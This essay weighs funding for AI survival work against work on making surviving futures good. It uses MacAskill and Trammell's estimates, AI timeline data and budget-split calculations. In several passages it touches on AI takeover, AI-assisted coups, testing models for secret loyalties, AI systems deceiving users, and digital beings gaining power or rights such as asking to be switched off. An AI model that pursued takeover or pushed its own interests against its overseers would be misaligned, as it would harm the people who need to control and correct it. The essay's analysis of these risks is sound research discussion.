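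Such an AI could still refuse to help with a coup, because risk aversion about resources doesn't make it obey whoever owns it. But an offer of payment works only if the AI believes that people will pay. It can't sue them, and it may suspect the offer is a test. MacAskill suggests that a dedicated non-profit could hold the money, and that companies could agree on "honesty strings", phrases they promise never to use deceptively. Since companies often test AI systems by deceiving them, they would have to keep that promise even when breaking it would make a test more realistic. Nobody yet knows whether training can make an AI reliably risk-averse when the stakes are enormous.

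### Rights for digital beings

West warned that digital beings with rights could take power from humans. In a comment on Forethought's announcement of the *Better Futures* series, JackM replied that many people would call a world full of happy digital beings a flourishing one, even if humans no longer ran it, and that West's worry came from a misplaced feeling that humans have a special status.

In terms of the formula, they disagree about F − V. If digital beings would run the world as well as humans would, F − V is zero and nothing is lost in the long run when they take over. If they would run it much worse, giving them voting rights early could be a disaster. Neither of them can know which is true. In a related exchange about whether humans should give way to happier aliens, JackM admitted that it would be almost impossible in practice to be confident enough to act on such a view. David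 Mathers found the idea chilling and compared it to the excuse that settlers could displace Native Americans because the land would then support more people.

JackM's argument is a good reason not to treat human control as valuable in itself when thinking about the far future, but a poor reason to give up control now, while nobody can tell whether AI systems are happy or would treat others well. Waiting could also do harm, because if the systems can suffer, we may be mistreating huge numbers of them in the meantime.

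Some rights may ease the conflict. MacAskill distinguishes welfare rights, such as being able to ask to be switched off, from economic and political rights. Good treatment and a right to earn money would improve an AI's situation from its own point of view, so it would have less reason to rebel. Having to pay AI systems for their work would also slow AI progress. These rights could therefore raise both S and F, while the right to vote is most likely to end human control. Economic rights carry some of the same risk, because AI systems that earned most of the world's income could buy a great deal of influence.

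### Delay and competition

Slowing AI no longer helps improve the future if only the more responsible developers slow down. The strongest argument for delay is that mistakes with superintelligence could be permanent, so even one more year of preparation might be very valuable. The strongest argument for keeping up is that a careful country that stops may hand the lead to a reckless or authoritarian one, which would lower both S and F. MacAskill notes that rules only some countries follow put those countries at a disadvantage.

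A large lead in AI would let one country slow down safely. The US might get one through export controls, better protection against theft and visas for Chinese AI researchers, but it would then hold the kind of concentrated power that MacAskill fears. He therefore prefers a lead shared by several democracies, or one in which power within the leading country is spread across several companies with strong safeguards against a coup.

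Rivals could also agree to slow down together. China might let the US go first if the US credibly promised to share power and respect China's sovereignty, and if China could verify that promise by tracking chips or researchers. On a smaller scale, the US could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations a year, keep that pledge and invite China to do the same. MacAskill compares this to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating in a single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating because each can punish the other in the next round.

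The threat of punishment works only if both countries expect a next round. If one country thinks six more months of secret progress would make it permanently dominant, the threat will no longer deter it. Limits on power stations and chip factories are therefore more promising than limits on software, since rivals can see a construction site long before it is finished. MacAskill thinks spies would notice a software speed-up too, but they would have to notice it quickly.

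### Why the safest project is rarely the best overall

Despite so much overlap, the foundation probably can't fund the best work on quality just by funding the best safety work. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Greg Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. The opera may well do some good for human welfare, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best option for both, and Oliver more likely makes the claim because he loves opera.

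Lewis explains the statistics in an earlier post, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. For every 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 who are three above. Probably none of the 10 is exceptionally conscientious, but about 11 of the 500 will be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those 11 will be richer than a typical member of the 10. So the richest person is probably very intelligent, but not the most intelligent.

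MacAskill and Trammell argue that because the value of the future is the product of S and F, the project that does most for S is very unlikely to be the one that most increases the product when there are many projects to choose from. Pursuing one aim to the extreme can also directly harm the other, just as an athlete who trains only for throwing gets worse at running. A funder who wanted the greatest possible safety, regardless of what else was lost, would end up with something like a strong world government.

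The foundation's loss from choosing projects by safety alone depends on how the projects vary. If gains through survival and gains through flourishing are normally distributed, equally variable and uncorrelated, the safest project exceeds the average project's value by about 71% as much as the best project does, on average. If the correlation is 0.5, this rises to 87%. If gains through flourishing vary only a tenth as much as gains through survival, because hardly anyone knows how to produce them, the figure is over 99% even with no correlation. Someone who thinks Flourishing is intractable can therefore accept everything Lewis says and still choose by safety alone.

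Lewis gives other conditions under which one option may well be best on both measures. There may be only a few options, or one may be so far ahead on the first measure that no other can overtake it. The foundation has just two candidates, so it wouldn't be very surprising if the takeover researcher were better for both aims. If the foundation knew only how much each project reduced risk, the one that reduced it most would still be its best guess for both aims, but it usually knows more than that. One reader replied to MacAskill's post *Clarifying "Extinction"* that the best plans may serve several aims at once, but that it is still worth asking which aim to target when making them.

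Lewis also treats it as a warning sign when someone accepts an important new argument and then changes nothing. The foundation can look for this in an interview. If the takeover researcher says her work is also excellent for the quality of the future, the foundation should ask which projects she would drop or redesign if quality counted as well as safety. She might move from making AI systems obey their operators to making sure no single operator can turn them against everyone else. If she wouldn't change any of her projects, she could still be right, but she has probably been looking for extra reasons to do what she already wanted.

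## Whether the work is premature or unfocused

The takeover researcher has a simpler argument for her job than the claim that safety work is also best for quality. If AI takes over, people will never get to decide what rights digital minds should have or who may settle which star. If it doesn't, they can make those decisions later, with help from far better AI. So the foundation should hire her now and leave the values researcher's questions to people who will know more than he does.

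Other critics would object to his job even if advanced AI were fifty years away. They can't tell what he is trying to achieve, or how anyone would know if he had achieved it.

### Why some questions can't wait

A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if existential risk will be especially high in the next few years, it makes sense to concentrate on survival until the risk falls. MacAskill agreed, but only where somebody really will take up the other problems later. He thinks people generally overstate the argument for postponing them.

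In their list of preparations for advanced AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example where waiting is clearly right. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than chemists can, a chemist who searches by hand today helps only the patients who need the drug before then. Some work on Flourishing may also be better left until AI can help. In their supplement for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell accept that questions such as who governs distant space will come up late, when plenty of AI labour will be available to work on them.

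Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. People who want to seize power already have money, contacts and official positions, so they could succeed with AI that is less capable than an AI system would have to be to take over by itself. If superintelligence came later, they would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities also disappear early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Governments are now settling the first rules on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many military drones they build later. Another opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future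 resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so they have a reason to promise now that the winner will share, but a country that has already won has no such reason.

Even work that can wait may need an early start. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and superintelligent AI might not speed up negotiations much. Politicians and company heads usually hold their posts for several years, so the people who will make the decisions may already be in those posts. If AI transforms the world within a few years, they will have little time to learn about digital minds or space law while it happens.

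### A rule for deferring questions

These replies suggest that the foundation should leave a question for later only if it will still be open then, and people will want to answer it and be better able to do so. The table applies this rule to five questions. The entries are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Question | Will it stay open? | Will later people want to answer it? | Will they be better able to? | What to do now |
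|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should control the most capable AI? | Not after a successful coup | The winners won't | Only if they still have a say | Work on it |
| Who may own what companies mine from asteroids? | Perhaps not, because early rules may set a precedent | The owners may resist | Probably | Work on it |
| What rights should digital minds have? | Less and less, as people come to profit from owning them | Doubtful | Probably, if we learn more about consciousness | Seek temporary protections |
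| Who should get other star systems? | Only until someone sends the first probes | Probably, if several groups still share power | Yes | Keep it open and defer the answer |
| Should people use technology to fix their children's values? | Probably for some years | Probably | Yes | Mostly wait |

On the last question, MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves see limited value in preparing now, though they would like a few people to become experts.

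The rule seldom gives a clear yes or no, so the foundation has to weigh the three conditions against each other. Suppose it could get countries to adopt a permanent scheme for dividing up star systems this year, with a 55% chance that the scheme is an improvement and a 45% chance that it does equal harm. Acting now is then worth 10% of a certain improvement (55% − 45%). People deciding later, with better advice, might be right 80% of the time, which is worth 60% (80% − 20%). But there may be only a 70% chance that the question stays open, and a 60% chance that those people will care about getting it right. That reduces the value of waiting to about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 60%), which is still much better than acting now. Acting now would be better only if the question had less than about a 28% chance of staying open.

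The foundation could try to keep the question open instead of answering it or ignoring it. On the same figures, a project that raised the chance of the question staying open from 70% to 80% would add 3.6 points, over a third of what the permanent rule would achieve. Such a project would also be much easier to defend, since nobody would have to know the right way to divide the universe.

MacAskill and Trammell consider a 90% discount for doubts about timing, which would reduce a 36-to-1 lead in scale to 3.6 to 1, and a 12-to-1 lead to 1.2 to 1. But timing is one of their reasons for guessing that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so using both that guess and the discount would count timing twice. A uniform discount also makes little sense under the deferral rule. Work against coups needs hardly any discount for being early, while a detailed plan for the use of distant galaxies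 might deserve a discount of nearly 100%.

### How much time is left

Work in a new field can also come too late. MacAskill is optimistic because of the history of AI safety. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled the 2012 and 2013 seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said the impact of such early work is one reason he now works on Flourishing. But early AI safety researchers had more than a decade before AI systems could do a day's work by themselves. In 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought work in the most neglected areas looked better if AGI was at least three years away, and recent evidence makes it risky to count on having that long.

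*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The paper comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It reports that the time horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If this continued, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours in a year's time, or seven weeks of full-time work. After three years and ten doublings, they would manage tasks of over 27,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

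Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. These estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts us less than a year from AI that fully takes over the work of improving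 itself.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too aggressive. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes there. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the length implied by METR's trend is 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google does. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of only about 18 months at METR's rate. Naam adds that the gap is growing, in which case the delay could be much longer. Even if he is right, the foundation can't rely on having ten years.

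The foundation should therefore ask how soon each project would produce results. Suppose it thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within one year and a 65% chance of arriving within four, and suppose a project is useless unless it is finished before then. A one-year project to test AI systems for secret loyalties keeps 90% of its expected value. A four-year effort to build an academic field around digital minds keeps 35%, so it would have to be over two and a half times as valuable, if finished in time, to be the better choice. The takeover researcher faces the same deadline, though she can join an established field instead of building one.

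Short timelines don't mean that the foundation should plan only for them. MacAskill and Mia Taylor titled a January 2026 essay *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. One reason to agree is that few new projects will make much difference if AGI arrives next year, so a slow project may do most of its good in scenarios where AGI arrives later. But the pace of AI progress does weaken another piece of MacAskill and Trammell's advice, that many people should build up skills or savings until the field offers better opportunities. Money saved until 2032 may arrive after the decisions it was meant to influence.

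We could also try to gain time by pausing AI. In the EA Forum exchange about this, the respondent who preferred a pause in two years assumed that the world could manage only one, and so should take it when AI could help most. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked why there should be only one, since a first pause could set a precedent and leave behind the institutions needed for a second. The respondent worried that a first pause might instead discredit the idea if it achieved nothing, and thought that pausing just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Both effects seem possible. Either way, a pause gives the values researcher time only if somebody uses it to work on his questions.

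### Whether AI can do this research later

Waiting makes most sense if future AI will be good at the questions we leave to it. In August 2026 the evidence on this was mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's AI agents had outdone experienced researchers at reducing misbehaviour in small models, but only on failures the agents could measure.

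Baig, Joren and Benton tested something closer to the values researcher's job in *TASTE*, published the same month. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score 45% or 55%, so 60% is not far above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, they scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The experts could also be wrong, but it would be hard to tell whether a model disagreed with them because its judgment was better or because it was bad at the task.

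METR's tests in November had similar results. Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The usual explanation is that developers can train models by trial and error only where they can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

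Dai has warned for years that AI might fall behind in philosophy and long-range strategy for this reason. He fears that it could even slow progress in these fields by producing persuasive bad arguments faster than people can refute them. The respondent who wanted a later pause was more hopeful, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments as chemists do. Dai has accepted that this could make philosophy one of the faster fields if AI becomes good at it.

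The 2026 tests support Dai about present models but are weak evidence about those of 2028, since models have gone from hopeless to excellent at other tasks in less than two years. The foundation can reasonably expect later AI to be better at these questions than today's. But it shouldn't assume that good judgement will arrive at the same time as the ability to build weapons or send probes to other stars, and a gap of even a year could be dangerous.

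Early work can narrow that gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good training data and writing well-defined questions, so that AI can help with a problem a few months sooner. People can also influence who gets access to superintelligent advice and whether that advice is flattering. The values researcher could start on all of this without answering any deep question about the future. For instance, if he produced a few hundred difficult cases with carefully argued expert judgements, AI companies could at least measure whether their models were improving.

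### What the field is trying to achieve

Work on some Flourishing questions is premature, but the field as a whole is not. The other complaint is that Flourishing is a label for a collection of separate topics rather than a single field. Preventing coups, giving AI a good character, protecting digital minds and rewriting election rules have little in common except that each might improve the long run. MacAskill and Trammell themselves describe the work as "highly inchoate and pre-paradigm" and admit that it is often hard to contribute anything meaningful.

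There is also no agreed measure of success. The value of F depends on what happens over millions of years, so nobody can measure whether it is rising from year to year. Survival work has a milder version of the same problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether a decade of AI safety research has made us any safer, and nobody can prove that it has. But safety researchers agree on what a disaster would look like, and can count smaller failures of the same kind, such as AI systems that deceive their users. By contrast, two people working on Flourishing may disagree about whether a given event was good.

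Some of the research questions may have no answers that we could check. One question in MacAskill's agenda is how likely a future society is to get most things right but something crucial wrong, such as the treatment of digital minds. The reviewer who criticised his series in 2025 thought it essentially impossible to answer this, or to say whether rich future people will act on ideology or self-interest. The reviewer is probably right about the questions as they stand. Researchers could study narrower versions, such as how people's giving changes when they suddenly become rich, but they would have to guess how far the results apply to people who each own a galaxy.

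The EA Forum user jackva, who advises wealthy people outside the effective altruism movement, made the more practical objection that almost no donor asks whether a project mainly prevents extinction or mainly improves the worlds that survive, so settling the question would guide hardly anyone. He thought it took attention from longtermist priorities that still lack money. Tremlett replied that AI safety covers such different problems that someone choosing a career or a grant might well need the distinction. jackva is right about most philanthropists, but a funder choosing between two candidates might well need the distinction, as Tremlett says. Even that funder, though, learns more by comparing the candidates' projects than by comparing Surviving and Flourishing in general.

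### Viatopia as an aim

MacAskill's main answer to all this is viatopia, a society that can find its own way to a near-best future. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), first published as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to look around. They don't know where they should end up, but they know they will choose better from there.

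MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim straight at it, and later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill likes much about it but doubts it will be enough when many huge problems arrive at once. Someone who looks only for the next clear improvement might rush AI development because it could cure diseases, and accept a high risk of permanent disaster.

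To work out what viatopia needs, MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar all-purpose needs, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

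Viatopia is a more general version of the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Ord wanted humanity to undertake once it was safe. MacAskill now thinks this period might not have to be long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking in a short time. The long reflection fits the deferral rule, since its purpose is to keep questions open until people can answer them. But somebody has to make the world safe and stable first, and stop anyone from acting before the reflection ends.

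This largely answers the worry about imposing today's values, because the values researcher can work for a future in which people are free to reject everything he believes. It also gives his scattered projects a common purpose. Preventing coups keeps power spread out, delaying space settlement keeps options open, and better reasoning tools help people choose between those options.

When Wiblin asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours it was deliberately a "framework concept", meant to organise our thinking. He said it still rules some things out. People who aim for viatopia shouldn't hand the world to an AI that pursues their favourite moral theory, and they should resist concentrating power even when it might lower existential risk. He also thinks they should ask who holds power, including whether AI systems and future generations do, and when and how society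 makes its biggest decisions. He stresses that these questions matter more than his current answers.

One commenter on the essay, Simon, thought that markets could lead to viatopia by themselves if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that economic theory implies only that such markets will reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that billions of people could still be poor in that outcome. Simon agreed that redistribution would be needed too. The exchange shows that the concept leaves open much of how to reach viatopia, even for people who share the goal.

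Viatopia doesn't help much with priorities either. MacAskill complains that protopians can't say whether to speed AI up for abundance or slow it down for safety. But his own list includes both abundance and a low risk of catastrophe, and he doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other. Viatopia also doesn't help the foundation choose between its candidates, because the takeover researcher works on one of the things a viatopia needs.

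We also can't use viatopia to measure progress. In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. With S at 80% and F at 10%, our society stands at 8%. But to check whether a society has passed 50%, we would have to estimate the value of its whole future, and people wanted a measure because that is hard to do.

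David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than at describing utopia. Part of the answer is that people can often agree on a procedure when they disagree about the result. MacAskill's example is the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where delegates designed a system of government that later generations could amend. But people who design a procedure can also build their moral errors into it without noticing. The same delegates counted an enslaved person as three fifths of a free one when they shared out seats in Congress.

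### Nobody knows how to reflect

Dai made the most serious objection in the comments on the essay. MacAskill wants people to reflect on their values and wants the better arguments to win, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai also thinks that most people lack both the mental capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI will probably make this worse or at least not fix it. He sees no solution without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that would show the right way to think about values so convincingly that everyone accepted it.

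MacAskill is hardly more optimistic. He told Wiblin that people may not want to reflect, may do it badly, or may start from intuitions so mistaken that even good reflection leads them astray. He thinks the most likely failure is that they will accept a moral argument but not act on it, as many people do with arguments for vegetarianism. He therefore puts more hope in compromise. If a minority had the right values and cared enough about them, they could trade with everyone else. For example, if a tenth of humanity cared mainly about how people use distant galaxies, while the rest mostly wanted comfortable lives near home, the minority could trade its share of the solar system for most of the galaxies, and both groups would be happy.

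This makes Dai's bar much easier to meet, because it doesn't require everyone to agree on a method of reflection. But some people still have to find the right values, and we might have no way of telling who they are. A viatopia might therefore preserve our options for centuries without making us any better at choosing between them. That would still be better than losing the options, so Dai's objection is a reason to put more work into how people and AI systems reason about values. Few people work on that, and it is hard to see what finished work would look like.

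The charge of lacking focus therefore still counts against funding Flourishing as a cause in general, but not against every project under that heading. Before the foundation hires the values researcher, it should ask him to name a decision that someone will make in the next two years, the change he wants to bring about, and what would convince him that he had failed. He can answer easily if he plans to get an AI company to test its models for secret loyalties, but he will need a much narrower project if he plans to help humanity reflect.

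## Dividing the next unit of money or work

Even if the values researcher can name a decision he would change, the foundation still has to choose whether to pay him or the takeover researcher. MacAskill and Trammell give a figure for each step of that comparison, but never multiply them together. The product tells the foundation how much good its next dollar would do:

value of solving 1% of a problem × percentage solved by 1% more resources × percentage that one dollar adds to the resources

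These terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. That gives:

- at the low end, 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10
- at the high end, 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000
- if neglectedness and tractability cancel out, 100

By their own figures, the next dollar does 10 to 1,000 times as much good if it goes to Flourishing. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". The words "at least" make this technically consistent with a ratio of 100, but few people would use that phrase to compare saving 100 lives with saving one.

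### Why the conclusion is weaker than the figures

Caution about speculative estimates explains part of the gap. In Forethought's introductory essay, MacAskill says doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that Flourishing ranks higher. The foundation can calculate how much such doubts should matter. Suppose that, before seeing any figures, it expected the two aims to differ by a factor of about three in either direction, and that it thinks the calculated ratio of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of 30. If it treats both uncertainties as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, it should give the calculation only a tenth of the weight, and its best guess becomes 100^0.1, or about 1.6. If the calculation is likely to be wrong by only a factor of three, it should get half the weight, and the best guess is 10. But the answer depends heavily on the starting expectation, and MacAskill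 and Trammell don't state one.

The link between neglectedness and tractability, which MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge, doesn't explain the gap. If high neglectedness usually comes with low tractability, the extremes of 10 and 1,000 become less likely, but the middle figure is still 100.

The scale figure is a better explanation. If we average the gains in MacAskill and Trammell's three scenarios instead of the ratios, Flourishing is about 12 times larger in scale. The overall range is then 1.2 to 120, and the low end can fairly be called "the same ballpark". I think their cautious conclusion is better supported than the figure of 100.

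### Three readers

Suppose three people accept the same ranges for neglectedness and tractability but disagree about scale. Ada accepts MacAskill and Trammell's figure of 100. Hugo uses 12. Clara thinks S and F are both 50%, so her scale ratio is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 1. The table shows how many times as much good each thinks the next dollar would do in Flourishing as in Surviving.

| Reader | 10 times more neglected, 100 times less tractable | The two cancel out | 100 times more neglected, 10 times less tractable |
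|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (scale 100) | 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10 | 100 | 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000 |
| Hugo (scale 12) | 12 × 10 ÷ 100 = 1.2 | 12 | 12 × 100 ÷ 10 = 120 |
| Clara (scale 1) | 1 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 100 ÷ 10 = 10 |

Ada would fund Flourishing whichever column is right. Hugo would too, though he should be close to indifferent if the first column is right. Clara can't decide from these figures and has to look at the particular projects.

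Scale affects the results most. Moving from Clara's estimate to Ada's multiplies every result by 100, while neglectedness and tractability each vary only tenfold. But tractability is the input most likely to reverse the ranking, because it can fall to zero. If Flourishing projects are as likely to do harm as good, and the harm would be as large, all nine figures become zero. If Flourishing is 30 times more neglected, survival ranks higher on Clara's estimate when Flourishing is more than 30 times less tractable. The threshold is 360 times on Hugo's estimate and 3,000 times on Ada's.

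MacAskill writes that better estimates of S and F would be very valuable for setting priorities, though this is true only of estimates that could change a decision. Learning that the scale ratio is 9,801 instead of 36 would rarely change one, but learning that it is 1 often would. Researchers should therefore spend more effort on whether surviving futures might reach half of the best possible value than on whether they would reach 5% or 1% of it.

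The foundation might notice some of its mistakes within a few years. If it has overestimated tractability, the values researcher may publish several papers without any company or ministry changing what it does. If it has overestimated neglectedness, he may finish a test for secret loyalties and find that an AI company had already built one. But if it has underestimated F, nothing this century is likely to reveal the error. The foundation can schedule a review of its tractability and neglectedness estimates, but for scale it has to make a choice that looks reasonable across a range of values of F.

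### From a ranking to a split

A ratio of 12 in favour of Flourishing doesn't mean that all the money should go there, because the next dollar does less good as a field grows. With logarithmic returns, the total value from spending x on Flourishing and y on survival is

a × ln(x) + b × ln(y)

where a and b are each problem's scale multiplied by its tractability. The next dollar is worth a/x in one field and b/y in the other. If a/x is larger, moving a dollar to Flourishing does more good, so the best split of a fixed budget is the one where the two are equal. That happens when x/y = a/b.

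Suppose Hugo controls the whole field's budget of $2 billion and thinks Flourishing is 30 times less tractable than Survival. For him a/b is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4, so Flourishing should get 0.4 ÷ 1.4 of the budget, or 29% ($571 million). Survival gets the other $1,429 million. Neglectedness no longer affects the calculation, because it shows only how far the current split is from the best one.

The best share for Flourishing varies a great deal between the three readers:

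| Reader | 10 times less tractable | 30 times less tractable | 100 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| Hugo | 55% | 29% | 11% |
| Clara | 9% | 3% | 1% |

On the narrow estimate of $32 million, Flourishing now gets about 1.6% of the money. This is below every figure in the table except the last. Clara might therefore want 97% of all money to go to survival and still think the next dollar should go to Flourishing. However, if AI governance counts as Flourishing, the current share is about 31%, and Hugo may already have the split he wants. (He would also have to redo his estimate of tractability, since governance work is probably easier to make progress on than the rest.)

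Getting the split somewhat wrong does less harm than one might expect. If everyone adopted Hugo's share of 29% but Clara's 3% was right, the loss would be equivalent to cutting the survival budget by about a fifth. That is serious if an AI takeover is likely soon, but most of the survival work would still happen.

Logarithmic curves are least reliable for very small fields, and nobody could spend $571 million well on Flourishing next year. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, thinks the AI field as a whole will soon be short of organisations rather than money. It cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropists' intended spending. If that is right, Hugo's 29% is a target to reach over several years, and the first grants should help people start organisations.

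### Who is deciding

A $10,000 gift is too small to noticeably change how much good the next dollar does in either field, so a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should give it all to the best opportunity she can find, even though a mix is best for donors as a group. EA Funds argues that most individuals would do better to give through a fund, because the projects that are easiest to find are often the ones that least need more money. It has an interest in saying so, but it concedes that some well-informed donors could outperform it. A donor who uses a fund also accepts the fund's split between the two aims.

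A large foundation can change the fields it funds. With survival spending at $1,950 million, Hugo would favour Flourishing until it received 40% as much, or $780 million. A foundation with $100 million a year could give everything to Flourishing without reaching that point, though it would probably run out of good projects before spending it all. It also has to predict how other donors will respond. If it funds all the best work on digital minds, they might move their money to AI safety, and the overall split would change less than the foundation intended.

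About 11 people work on survival for every one working on Flourishing. If we use that figure for neglectedness, Hugo's ratio for the next worker is 12 × 11 ÷ 30, or 4.4. This ratio describes a typical worker, so someone choosing a career can learn little from it about what they would achieve themselves. An engineer who would be five times as productive at testing AI systems as at writing about space law should work on AI safety, even if he agrees with Hugo about everything. Differences that large seem common in research. MacAskill and Trammell think Flourishing suits generalists who take ethics seriously, including unusual ideas such as digital rights, and who can switch between theory and concrete projects in a messy new field. They write that for many other people the loss from poor fit would be too great.

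They also say that personal fit will often settle the choice of career. This makes sense if both fields are already close to their best sizes, because the next typical worker would then do about as much good in either. It makes less sense on Ada's figures, where the next worker would do about 37 times as much good in one field as in the other, because few people are 37 times better at one kind of research than another. The career advice therefore fits a scale ratio of 12 much better than one of 100.

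The same reasoning applies to the foundation's two candidates. Each can be rated by the ratio of what they would achieve to what a typical person in their field would. On Hugo's figures, the foundation should hire the takeover researcher if her ratio is more than 4.4 times the other candidate's.

Unlike an outside donor, an AI company helps create the risk of takeover. If it cut its safety team to pay for work on Flourishing, it might make its own products more dangerous, which a donor can't do by choosing one grant over another. It should therefore treat adequate safety as a condition of building powerful systems, not as one cause among several. But it can also do things for Flourishing that outsiders can't, such as changing how its models reason about ethics or letting auditors check them for secret loyalties. These cost little compared with training a model, so a company has less excuse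 than a foundation for choosing only one aim.

### What people recommend

MacAskill and Trammell recommend a diversified portfolio with significant work on both aims. They don't suggest percentages.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who now works for Forethought, goes further. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, written as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues that improving good futures is a better use of extra effort than reducing existential risk. His simple model has a 10% chance of extinction. If we survive, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and any other future is worth 1% as much. He calculates that the extinction risk reduces expected value by as much as a 1.9-percentage-point drop in the chance of a near-best future would. The correct result from his figures is about 1.2 points, which makes his case slightly stronger.

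He thinks a concerted research effort might raise the chance of a near-best future by a few percentage points. In his model, that would do more good than ending all risk of extinction, so his conclusion depends heavily on a guess for which he gives little evidence. His other main argument is that only about ten people work specifically on this problem. He writes that if pressing a button had halved the value of the world, at least 100 people should be looking for a way to undo the damage, even if it was probably irreversible. This is a good argument for having a small field. But about 100 people may already work on Flourishing by the broader count, and the analogy doesn't show that the next person would do more good there than in AI safety.

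At the other end, some people would keep nearly all effort on preventing AI takeover. In the comments on Forethought's announcement, Seth Herd accepted MacAskill's reasoning about scale but wanted only to "tilt a little" towards flourishing. He thinks aligning AI is the crux for both survival and flourishing. Another commenter thought that if we survive superintelligent AI, and nobody uses it to set up a permanent dictatorship, the AI can work out how to keep us safe afterwards. People who also expect it to work out how to make the future excellent should have a high F, and their split will look more like Clara's.

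Others agree with the priority because they doubt anything else would work. A post in the Forum's 2025 debate week argued that long-term trajectories are so complex, and evidence about them so scarce, that improving the future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk. Riché replied that AI governance and technical alignment are among the best ways to improve futures in which we survive. If he is right, someone who spends everything on AI safety could be following either side's advice.

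### What funders decided in 2026

EA Funds explained its choice most directly. In 2026 it closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, and launched a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start. The new fund will concentrate on technical AI safety and governance. It can also support work on "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, but EA Funds expects these to be a "small minority of grants". EA Funds says the Forum's debate weeks helped inform this decision, though it gives no calculation for the split. The main category also includes governance after AGI, much of which MacAskill would count as Flourishing, so Flourishing may receive more than a small minority of grants.

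Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, expects to distribute $20–40 million through it in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his published priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, as well as "positive moralities" and using AI to assist human intelligence. Most of the grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, so this too is a mixed portfolio that leans towards survival.

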